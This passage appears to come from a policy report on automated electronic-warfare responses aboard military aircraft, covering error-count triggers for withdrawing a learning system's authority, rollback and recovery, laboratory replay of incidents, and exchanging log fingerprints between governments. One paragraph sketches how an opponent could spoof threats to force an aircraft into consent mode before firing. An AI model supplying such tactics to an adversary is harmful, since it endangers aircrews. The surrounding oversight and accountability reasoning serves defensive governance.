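| Its learned preferences move outside the tested range | Learning, with a return to the last approved version |

The number of errors that triggers withdrawal depends on the error rate the commander has already accepted. If wrong releases occur at random, on average once every 50 hours as in the earlier example, a trigger of two would withdraw authority unnecessarily on about 5 in 1,000 five-hour flights. A trigger of three would do so on about 1 in 6,500, but a faulty system would keep its authority for longer. Crews may not realise during the flight that a release was wrong, so some triggers will work only after landing, when staff compare the records of several aircraft.

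An opponent who knew the triggers for withdrawal could also exploit them by imitating enough threats to force an aircraft back into consent mode, then firing a missile when the crew had only two seconds to respond. Withdrawing authority for only a single response or library entry limits this danger. An uncrewed aircraft without a radio link would have no defence in consent mode, so it should fall back to a tested fixed program with a small set of responses. *Accelerated Mission Software* already lists rollback and recovery mechanisms among the requirements that software must address.

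The system should regain its authority only after engineers have found the cause of the error and tested the correction. A few flights without an error are weak evidence that the fault is gone. After three such flights, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent, so the system could still be making errors on more than half of its flights.

### Investigating with secret signals

Neither side will want to reveal its signals after an incident. A country that publishes its recording of a foreign radar shows the owner how well it can intercept and identify that radar. Publishing how its aircraft responded may help an opponent defeat that response next time. This may be why Japan published no receiver recordings during the December 2025 radar dispute.

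Investigators with the necessary clearances can still do most of the work in a laboratory. They should load the exact software and library from the flight, play the recorded signal and see whether the system repeats the release. They can then change one item at a time, such as the library entry or the mode. If removing the entry stops the release, they have probably found the step where the error began. With a learning system, they also need the saved scores and the random numbers it used, or they may get a different response and wrongly conclude that the fault has gone.

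The laboratory cannot establish what a foreign crew meant to do. A recording from another aircraft, or from an ally, can at least show whether the signal was really there. The opponent's log would also help, but investigators should treat it cautiously because its owner could alter it. Governments could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance to exchange a digital fingerprint of each log soon after an incident. This short code is calculated from the file and reveals nothing useful about the signals. If a government later shows the log to an inspector both sides trust, the inspector can check that nobody has changed it since the exchange, though not that it was accurate to begin with.

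A public account can leave out frequencies and settings and still give the time, the place, the mode, the harm, and whether a person, a fixed program or a learning system started the response. An official outside the chain of command, with access to the secret file, should confirm that the account matches the evidence, because otherwise the service that made the mistake alone would decide how much to admit.
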